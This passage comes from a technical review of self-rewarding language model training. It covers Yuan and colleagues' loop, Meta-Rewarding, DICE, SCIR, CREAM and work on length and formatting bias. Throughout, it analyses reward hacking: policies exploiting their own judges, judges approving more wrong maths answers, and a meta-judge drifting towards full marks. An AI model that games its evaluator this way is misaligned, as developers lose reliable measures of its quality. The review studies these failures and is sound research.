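| Average answer length (presumably in characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: maths, coding and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
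| Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

These win rates were impressive for early 2024. $M_3$ beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than Claude 2 or the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did, though its training used only a few thousand human examples.

The other rows are less encouraging. Answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues say this may have contributed to the win rates. They also report small gains in maths and reasoning, and suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. From $M_1$ to $M_3$, scores fell on seven of nine standard benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained and point out that several of these benchmarks measure which of the given options gets the highest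 probability from the model, which the training didn't target. But GSM8K and Natural Questions are scored by exact match with the right answer, and scores on both also fell.

Most of the improvement in judging also came before the self-rewarding loop began. Training on human-ranked examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 points. With only 541 test examples, some of that 3-point gain could be chance. The test answers came from Open Assistant, so they don't show whether $M_3$ could rank its own answers, which by then were much longer than $M_1$'s.

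GPT-4 supplied the win rates and the MT-Bench grades. The researchers also compared answers blind and found a growing advantage over the fine-tuned baseline, but on only 50 prompts. Training also used an outside judge, Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints during DPO to decide when to stop. This could have kept some of the damage from reaching the next round. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran three iterations in a single setting, expected the gains to level off eventually, and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

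### How a judging error reaches the next judge

The equivalence between a judge and a reward model assumed a fixed score $s$. In a self-rewarding loop, each model $M_t$ has its own score $s_t$. If every round uses the previous model as its reference, the ideal DPO solutions multiply together, and after $n$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_{n+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_1(x,y) + s_2(x,y) + \dots + s_n(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

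The judges' errors therefore add up. Suppose $M_1$ overrates some kind of answer by 0.1 on the scale of $s$, and each round multiplies this error by a factor $g$. At $\beta = 0.1$, three rounds increase the odds of that kind of answer about 6 times if $g = 0.5$, 20 times if $g = 1$ and 116 times if $g = 1.5$. A judge that never changes has $g = 1$, and its error still accumulates because the KL penalty restarts from the latest model in every round. If $g$ is below 1, the total increase levels off however long training continues, at about 7 times for $g = 0.5$.

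There are reasons to expect the error to shrink. Judging an answer is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at answering questions should also get better at spotting bad answers. Yuan and colleagues think this is why their model's judging improved without new judging examples. Also, errors that vary randomly between prompts have no consistent effect to pass on to the next round of training.

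The judge's errors might grow over successive rounds because the judge and the policy share weights. If the model has learned something false, it may write the falsehood as a policy and approve it as a judge, and then no training pair will count against it. A policy with a separate judge may have to find the judge's blind spots by trial and error, while a self-judging policy can already be making the mistakes its judge misses. Judges' preference for probable text could add to the problem, because each round of DPO makes the winning kind of text more probable.

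Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, express the two cases in terms of gradients. Let $L_A$ be a loss that falls as the model's answers improve and $L_J$ one that falls as its judgments improve. If

$$\langle \nabla L_A, \nabla L_J \rangle > 0$$

then a small enough step towards better answers also improves the judge. Wrong labels replace $\nabla L_A$ with a corrupted gradient. If the corruption is bad enough to make the product negative, a small step makes the judge worse, and the next round starts with poorer labels. The proof covers only one step, so it doesn't establish that the damage will build up over many rounds.

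The problem persists with a separate reward model if developers keep retraining it on the policy's output. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses that loop as a game in which the policy's answers influence the next reward model. The paper traces collapse to policy training that ignores this influence.

### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds, and they present this as a safeguard against collapse.

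Their judge uses the log-probability of an answer under the current model as its reward, instead of a rubric, so answers that are already likely get the highest rewards. With $\beta = 1$ in the notation used here, the ideal result of each round is the old distribution squared and rescaled to sum to one. If a model starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. After three rounds the odds are about 26 to 1, and the model gives the first answer 96% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

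The theorem accordingly limits how often the final model lacks confidence in its own favourite answer $y_T^*$. With $n$ pairs per round, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely response. $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the starting model gives to its most likely response, so $\kappa_0$ is large when $p$ tends to be low.

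The second term in the brackets fades with more rounds. Because $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the one that stays. Going from one round to infinitely many can therefore at most halve the bound. Quality doesn't appear in the bound. The result supports the idea that self-rewarding makes a model more decisive, which is useful if its most likely answer is usually right.

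### More convincing answers to maths problems

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the loop on GSM8K, where a program can check the final answer. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem and judged whether each was correct, without seeing the solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning mode, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to detect.

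After two rounds, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. It accepted nearly all of the correct answers throughout, but the starting model's judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. This is overoptimisation, with the model's own judgement as the proxy. Over five rounds, the approval rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat. When Zhou chose the pairs by checking the answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the approval rate barely moved relative to it, so the judge's labels caused the inflation. Length alone doesn't explain the inflation, since the wrong answers that the judge accepted got shorter on average.

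Ignorance shared by the policy and its judge explains little of this. When the same model first solved each problem, it was right 93% of the time, and accepting only answers that matched its own cut false approvals to about 1%. It could have caught the errors, but seeing a finished answer misled it. Other models also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after the policy was trained. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. The policy exploited some weaknesses common to language models as judges, so replacing the self-judge with another model would have helped only partly.

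The size of the problem depends on how often the policy is wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89%, self-training produced no inflation. Zhou notes that the gap can never exceed the error rate. This follows from approval being capped at 100%, so it limits how much inflation is possible but doesn't predict how much will occur. Chance also affects the result. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval rose significantly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

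### How good does the judge have to be?

Zhu and colleagues measured how well a model judges the answers it currently writes, which Yuan and colleagues had not done. They ran the self-rewarding loop for three rounds on safety prompts. The model labelled its own answers safe or unsafe, and GPT-5 served as the gold judge.

Two Llama models started with answers of almost the same quality. GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and 88.6% of the 3-billion-parameter model's. But the larger model agreed with GPT-5 about its own answers 84.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the smaller one. After three rounds, the larger model's approval rate had risen to 92.2% and its agreement to 91.1%, while the smaller model's had fallen to 45.4% and 44.4%. Two Qwen models trained without trouble. Good initial answers evidently did not prevent collapse in a model that judged them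 poorly.

To check that judging was the cause, the researchers corrupted some of the 8B model's labels in the first round, then continued with two separate runs. One used the current model as the judge, as usual, and the other used a frozen copy of the starting model. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers GPT-5 approved. The first-round change is calculated from the reported totals.

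| Agreement with GPT-5 in the first round's labels | First round, same for both | Next two rounds, self-judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer. Almost a quarter of the labels were wrong, but training on them still improved the policy in the first round, so its answers would have shown no sign of a problem. The damage came later, and only when the judge was changing along with the policy. In the earlier calculation, this means $g$ was above 1.

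With uncorrupted labels, training with a frozen judge gave most of the benefit of self-rewarding on this task. The self-judging policy finished at 92.2% and the policy with the frozen judge at about 91.5%. These are single figures without a significance test, so the difference may not be real.

Both Llama models stopped benefiting when agreement fell below roughly 80%, but this isn't a general threshold. Qwen3-4B improved slightly on science questions despite starting at 78.5%, and Zhu and colleagues stress that the turning point depends on the model and the task. Agreement can be estimated with only 32 labelled answers. For a model that was training well, this estimate was typically within about 3 points of the full measurement, close enough to distinguish it from a model that wasn't.

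They also tried to protect the judge by halving the part of each update that would change its verdicts on 16 sample answers. The 3B model then finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, but it would still have done better without self-rewarding.

### Why the gains level off

Even a loop that avoids collapse may run out of useful pairs. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that, as the policy improves, its answers all tend to score highly, so the chosen and rejected answers become hard to tell apart. A score capped at 5 also leaves little room to separate good answers. The remaining gaps are more likely to come from noise or bias than from quality, but DPO trains on them in the same way. The paper's remedy is to take rejected answers from an earlier version of the model, which restores the contrast and gave better results than ordinary self-rewarding. This resembles delta learning,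 since the rejected answer is worse mainly because a weaker model wrote it.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly at maths, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers.

Few longer runs exist. Zhu and colleagues extended one experiment to six rounds, and quality kept falling. But they had manipulated the prompts to mislead the judge, so the result can't show what would happen over six ordinary rounds.

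Repeating the training loop doesn't by itself make overoptimisation worse. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds with a separate reward model and a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased each round as the reward model came closer to the gold model, although the gains began to level off after three rounds. That setup keeps adding information about what people want from outside the policy, whereas Yuan and colleagues' loop gets almost all of it before the first round.

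## Meta-Rewarding and DPO's implicit reward: attempts to repair self-judging

Yuan and colleagues trained their model to write better answers and hoped that its judging would also improve. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the judging too. Other researchers replaced the prompted judge with DPO's implicit reward, or compared several of the model's judgments and trusted them only where they agreed. These repairs are all meant to improve a model's labels without outside judgments, so the main question for each is where the improvement could come from.

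### Judging the judgments

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the original loop's judging examples, which are based on human rankings. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times, using the same five-point rubric as before. The average scores determined which answers formed a preference pair.

The new step builds preference pairs out of the judgments themselves:

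1. For each prompt, take the answer whose 11 scores vary the most, because the judge is least certain about it.
2. Show the model that answer with two of its own judgments, each a short justification and a score, and ask which one applies the rubric more accurately. In this role the model is a "meta-judge". Ask again with the judgments in the opposite order.
3. Repeat this for the other pairs of judgments and convert the wins into a rating for each judgment.
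4. Label the judgment with the highest rating as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.

DPO then trains the model on both kinds of pair. The ratings in step 3 are Elo scores, a system best known from chess. With $B_{mn}$ for the credit that judgment $m$ earned against judgment $n$, they are the numbers $\varepsilon$ that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

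This is the objective for training an explicit reward model, except that each judgment's score is a free parameter instead of the output of a network. Meta-Rewarding therefore fits a small Bradley-Terry model for every answer whose judgments it compares.

The credits also correct for position. If the judgment shown first wins 68% of all comparisons, a win in the first position earns 0.32 and a win in the second position earns 0.68.

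### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

Self-rewarding loops tend to produce increasingly long answers. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the original loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the evaluator's preference for long answers, rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

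Wu and colleagues deal with this when they select the pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores among the seven answers, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest one with a score in the range

$$\big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big]$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one with a score in the range

$$\big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\big]$$

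Take an invented case with $\rho = 0.4$ and four of the answers:

| Score | Length in characters | Label by score alone | Label with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2,600 | chosen | |
| 4.5 | 1,700 | | chosen |
| 4.1 | 2,400 | | rejected |
| 3.8 | 1,500 | rejected | |

The top range runs from 4.4 to 4.8 and the bottom range from 3.8 to 4.2. Without length control, the chosen answer is 1,100 characters longer than the rejected one. With length control, it is 700 characters shorter, but the score gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4. In general the gap can fall to $(1-2\rho)(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$, a fifth of the full range at $\rho = 0.4$, so stronger length control reduces the influence of the judge's quality scores.

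The developers have to choose $\rho$. In the Meta-Rewarding runs, they raised it from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth to keep answer length steady. In the last round of ordinary self-rewarding, increasing $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 shortened answers from 2,063 to 1,806 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 35.8%, but cut the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0%.

### How much the meta-judge contributed

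The table compares Meta-Rewarding with ordinary self-rewarding plus length control. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult, mostly technical questions, also graded by a GPT-4 model.

| | AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
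| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

The rise on AlpacaEval, from 22.9% to 39.4%, is large for an 8-billion-parameter model, and average response length barely changed. But ordinary self-rewarding with length control accounts for 10.0 of the 16.5 points and the judging examples for 2.6, which leaves 4.0 for the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, the judging examples account for 3.6 of the 8.5 points. Meta-Rewarding's final lead over ordinary self-rewarding there is 1.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.

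The researchers also trained on judgment pairs only in the first two rounds, yet the two methods were 0.6 points apart on AlpacaEval after the third, and most of the lead appeared in the fourth. A better judge might take a round or two to improve results, since the policy first has to be trained on its labels. The two runs also used different values of $\rho$ in the last round, though this probably matters little because $\rho$ had only a small effect on ordinary self-rewarding.

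Meta-Rewarding improved the policy a lot, but the evidence for a lasting improvement in the judge is thin. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% in the original model to 66.6% after two rounds of Meta-Rewarding, then fell to 63.0% by the final round. Wu and colleagues describe a notable increase, which is true of the second round but not of the final model. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original model, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 64.5% of the time after four rounds of Meta-Rewarding and 64.4% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Meta-Rewarding did better on a separate set of 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a clear preference, at 57.4% against 53.0%.

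Using an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to choose the answer pairs in the first round gave a lower AlpacaEval score (24.6%) than self-judging (27.9%). Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling has a length bias.

### A judge that learns to give full marks

The meta-judge developed biases of its own after one round of training:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
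| Prefers the first judgment when the scores are equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| Prefers the first judgment when the scores differ | 41.1% | 56.2% |

Asking the meta-judge to compare judgments in both orders gives some protection against position bias. If it picks whichever judgment comes first, both earn the same credit, and the comparison doesn't help rate them. This makes the training labels less informative but doesn't skew them.

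Nothing offsets the preference for high scores. In the second round, almost every comparison between judgments with different scores trained the judge to favor the higher score. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, and it began to award scores of 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric specifies whole numbers.

The judge's generosity does harm because scores can't rise above 5, so they bunch together near the top and the answers become harder to rank. Adding the same amount to every score would be harmless, since DPO only needs to know which answer scored higher. Wu and colleagues say that the bias towards high scores sped up this saturation, and that position bias held back further progress in the third round. The meta-judge was supposed to keep the judge accurate, but it was itself a proxy for accuracy that training could exploit, and adding a fourth role to judge the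 meta-judge would raise the same problem.

### Labelling answers with DPO's implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, drop the judging prompt. Their method, DICE, uses the policy's implicit reward to label new answers for another round of DPO. They started from two models trained on UltraFeedback, including Zephyr.

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. DICE scores each one with

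$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for length. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy from one round earlier, or the model from before DPO in the first round. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.

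Without the penalty, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average gap closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$, chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter.

UltraFeedback's own pairs are almost balanced in length, so the original labels don't obviously explain a gap of 1,031. The gap is partly so large because DICE takes the extremes of 16 answers. This multiplies the average length gap by about three, under the same assumptions that gave a factor of 1.8 for the original loop's four answers. The same search found that no penalty was needed when the model labelled its answers through a judging prompt. Here the reward learned through DPO had a worse length bias than the prompted judge.

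Almost all of the benefit depended on the penalty. After one round of training on new pairs alone, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 18.9% with the penalty, but only to 13.3% without it. Doubling $\alpha$ shortened the average answer from 2,109 to 876 characters and cut the win rate to 14.4%. A zero gap is also only a rule of thumb, because it relies on better answers being no longer, on average, than worse ones.

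The full method mixes in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs, a technique called experience replay. The table compares DICE with the same loop using a judging prompt, based on length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Zephyr, DICE | Zephyr, prompted judge | Llama-3-8B, DICE | Llama-3-8B, prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Round 1 | 19.0% | 15.4% | 25.1% | 20.3% |
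| Round 2 | 20.7% | 14.1% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| Round 3 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 20.6% | 16.9% |

DICE did better, then lost most of its gains in the third round. Chen and colleagues reused the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would have helped. They also chose some of their settings by AlpacaEval score, but the settings that did best there also did best on Arena-Hard.

### The reward model inside the policy

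This is the clearest case so far of a method that claims to need no reward model but still uses one. The implicit reward differs from an ordinary reward model only in having no separate network. It comes from fitting preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It can score any answer, and that score determines what the policy learns next.

DPO's implicit reward can also stand in for a reward model in other training methods. Chen and colleagues used it to label data for IPO, KTO (a related method that learns from individual good and bad examples) and SLiC's hinge loss, and all three beat their offline versions. They also used it as the reward for PPO, but the length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%.

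The algebra shows what repeating the process does. Suppose the first DPO run, starting from a model $\pi_0$, learns a score $s$ perfectly. If the labels in later rounds follow $s$ exactly as Bradley-Terry prescribes, with no length penalty or replay, the policy after $n$ further rounds is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(n+1)\,s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is what the first run would have produced with $\beta$ divided by $n+1$. Two extra rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ amount to a single run at about 0.033. The extra rounds add no information about quality and only push the policy harder towards the same target. Actual training departs from this ideal in both directions. DICE always labels the highest-scoring answer as the winner, which can push the policy harder still. But it also covers answers that the policy has only recently begun to write, which the original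 dataset left unconstrained.

The target itself came from a judge, since Zephyr's implicit reward is distilled from GPT-4's preferences. Chen and colleagues call the replayed UltraFeedback pairs human preference data, but GPT-4 labeled those pairs too.

The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, unlike the reward that Fu and colleagues analyse. The subtraction leaves only what preference training changed, so DICE needs a model that has already been through DPO.

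Being part of the policy may even make the implicit reward more accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a separate reward model from the same base model and on the same data, so in theory it should have learned the same scores as the implicit reward. They then compared both with GPT-4o's preferences on 500 pairs of the policy's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, the separate model on 62.4%, and an outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs on 65.6%. They conclude that the implicit reward has an advantage on the policy's own text, while large reward models do better across a wider range of tasks.

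### Two scores from the same model

A model that has been through self-rewarding can rate an answer through a judging prompt or through its implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the original loop with Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

This may be because the prompted judge was mostly guessing, rather than because the model had two conflicting sets of preferences. On RewardBench, a test of reward models with known correct labels, the judge was right about 50% of the time, and a judge that guesses will agree with anything half the time. The original loop used a 70-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter one may be too weak to judge by prompt. The smaller model's length-controlled win rate was 10.7% at both the start and end of three rounds.

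Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SCIR, trains on a pair only if both scores pick the same winner. If the two are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make their errors independently, a label on which they agree is right with probability

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two scores are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are 84% accurate. If one score is random, filtering for agreement doesn't improve accuracy. If both scores make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%.

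SCIR also adds a loss that pulls the two scores towards each other whenever one of them is confident. Agreement is weaker evidence once the model has been trained to agree with itself, but the RewardBench results are somewhat reassuring. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on agreed pairs rose from round to round under SCIR and fell without the extra loss.

SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% in three rounds. The same loop with Skywork-Reward-8B, a strong outside reward model, reached 15.9%. But SCIR used several judging prompts and a length penalty as well as its consistency loss. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round without the consistency loss, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%. Scores on grade-school maths didn't improve.

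Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the current model's rankings with those of the model from the previous round. Both rankings use implicit rewards. Instead of discarding doubtful pairs, CREAM gives the label a weight $C$ that depends on how consistent the two rankings are, and gives the reversed label the remaining $1-C$. The loss is then lowest when the gap in implicit reward between the two answers is

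$$\log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

The ideal gap is 1.4 for a weight of 0.8 and zero for a weight of 0.5. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $C = 1$, where the ideal gap is infinite. CREAM restores some of the protection that a separate reward model gives by underfitting labels that are too certain. It does not correct a bias that both rounds share, because a stable bias also produces consistent judgments.

### Anchoring the loop to an older model

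Consistency checks don't create new contrast between chosen and rejected answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured that contrast with GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge and found that the quality gap shrank ninefold over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

The method restores the gap between chosen and rejected answers by making the rejected ones worse and the chosen ones better. The current model scores seven of its own answers and seven from the starting model, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected answer. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Two rounds take about as much computing as four ordinary ones.

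For Llama-3.1-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from the old answers, since using them alone gave 25.7%. The advantage was smaller with a 70-billion-parameter model, at 38.7% compared with 35.6%.

A wider gap makes the judge's task easier without making the judge more accurate. The old answers also bring back the weakness of delta learning. Any habit the policy has picked up since the start, good or bad, now helps distinguish chosen from rejected answers. Selecting the best answers from the temporary model adds another step of optimisation against the same judge.

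A better judge still helped. Both the ordinary and the anchored loop did better when Auto-J, a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, scored the answers than when the model scored its own. A 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J did about as well as the model judging itself.

### What each repair can't detect

These methods need less outside information than a dataset of human preferences, but none of them starts from nothing.

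| Repair | Information from outside the loop | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | Human-ranked judging examples; a length rule set by the developers | Gaps in the rubric; mistakes that the judge and meta-judge share |
| DICE | GPT-4's labels, both learned and replayed; a length penalty | Biases in GPT-4's labels, other than length |
| SCIR | Judging examples; a length penalty | Mistakes on which both scores agree |
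| CREAM | The data used for the first fine-tuning | Biases that persist from one round to the next |
| Temporal self-rewarding | Judging examples; answers from the starting model | New habits that the judge wrongly likes |

Length is the one bias that most of these methods correct directly, because developers knew about it beforehand and can measure it without a judge. They have no such measure for an overconfident tone or a plausible false claim.

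Agreement between different models isn't enough either. In Zhou's 2026 experiments with maths problems, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the self-trained policy's wrong answers. Training against all three at once didn't solve the problem. Telling a single judge to recompute the solution hardly helped, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Having the judge commit to its own answer first still worked, even when it could see the policy's answer. When Zhou used this kind of check as the training signal, false approvals stayed at zero throughout.

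This check works because the judge's answer is largely independent of the policy's finished solution, whereas SCIR and CREAM compare two evaluations of the same text. It can't catch a mistake that the model also makes when it solves the problem independently. It also needs answers that can be matched, which rules out most of the open-ended prompts these loops train on.

Where true answers are available, a small number of them can keep self-judging from failing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning, using the model's own answers to questions about its work, such as whether a solution is correct, as the reward. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse.

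## Length and formatting: what small biases in the labels do

Most fixes for self-judging include a correction for length, but answers also get longer when people supply the labels. Training on human labels shows how much of the lengthening comes from preference training without an AI judge.

### Length growth under human labels

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations with an assistant and one for Reddit summaries. People leaned only slightly towards longer answers in both. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the conversations, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. After ordinary DPO, the policy's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ made them longer still,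 as expected from the two-answer example at the start.

A gap of 5% to 8% in the labels was enough to make the policy's responses longer, even though no AI had labelled anything. If a policy trained on an AI judge's labels, such as a self-rewarding model, also writes longer responses, that isn't by itself evidence that the judge favours length more than people do.

Park and colleagues trace the growth to how the implicit reward behaves on new text. Length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers the policy had written, but had little or no correlation with the reward on answers from the dataset.

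Some of that correlation is arithmetic, though, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. In text sampled from the policy, each token adds, on average, the KL divergence from the reference model at that point, which is positive. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit reward even if the policy isn't biased toward length. This makes the correlation weak evidence about why answers grew, but it may help explain why DICE, which ranks the policy's own answers by implicit reward, selected such long ones until its developers added a length penalty.

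### A length term in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The usual derivation then gives this loss for a pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because a longer chosen answer's length already accounts for part of its win, which leaves the policy less to learn from the pair. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the value used for the conversations, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

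A fixed penalty per token can't cancel the length bias for every pair. The judge described earlier picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty exactly cancels this bias if the answers differ by 85 tokens. If they differ by 40, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still favors the long answer by about 90 to 1, and if they differ by 200, it favors the short one by about 100,000 to 1.

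The penalty kept answers much closer to the starting model's length. At the same $\beta$, it hardly changed win rates against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4. The benefit appeared when Park and colleagues compared policies of equal average length. Policies with the penalty and a low $\beta$ had win rates nearly 20% higher on the conversations, and nearly 15% higher on the summaries, than policies kept short by a high $\beta$. Unlike a high $\beta$, which restricts every kind of change to the policy, the penalty leaves it free to change in ways other than length.

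Without the penalty, answers to the conversation prompts almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and the win rate peaked at that point. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving for two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. The researchers suspect that ordinary DPO learns length first because length is easy to learn, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

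### Who prefers bold text?

A policy can easily change other features besides length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first counted several of them in existing preference data. Each cell gives the figure for preferred answers, then the figure for rejected ones.

| Dataset | Labeller | Average words | Contain bold text | Contain a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192, 160 | 7.6%, 4.5% | 38.8%, 31.7% |
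| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325, 239 | 42.8%, 16.8% | 61.7%, 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198, 175 | 3.2%, 2.6% | 34.5%, 27.9% |

GPT-4's preferences look stronger than people's on AlpacaEval but not on UltraFeedback, where the length gap is smaller than in the human votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring four separate aspects of an answer, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, draws attention away from format. The counts can't show whether this is right, because the datasets contain different answers, and stronger models may simply use more bold text.

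Their second test avoids that problem. They took answers containing a feature, deleted the feature and changed nothing else, which gave 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often each labeller preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A labeller indifferent to format would score 50%.

| Labeller | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
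| GPT-4 Turbo, a prompted judge | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic, a fine-tuned judge | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |
| OffsetBias-RM, a reward model | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

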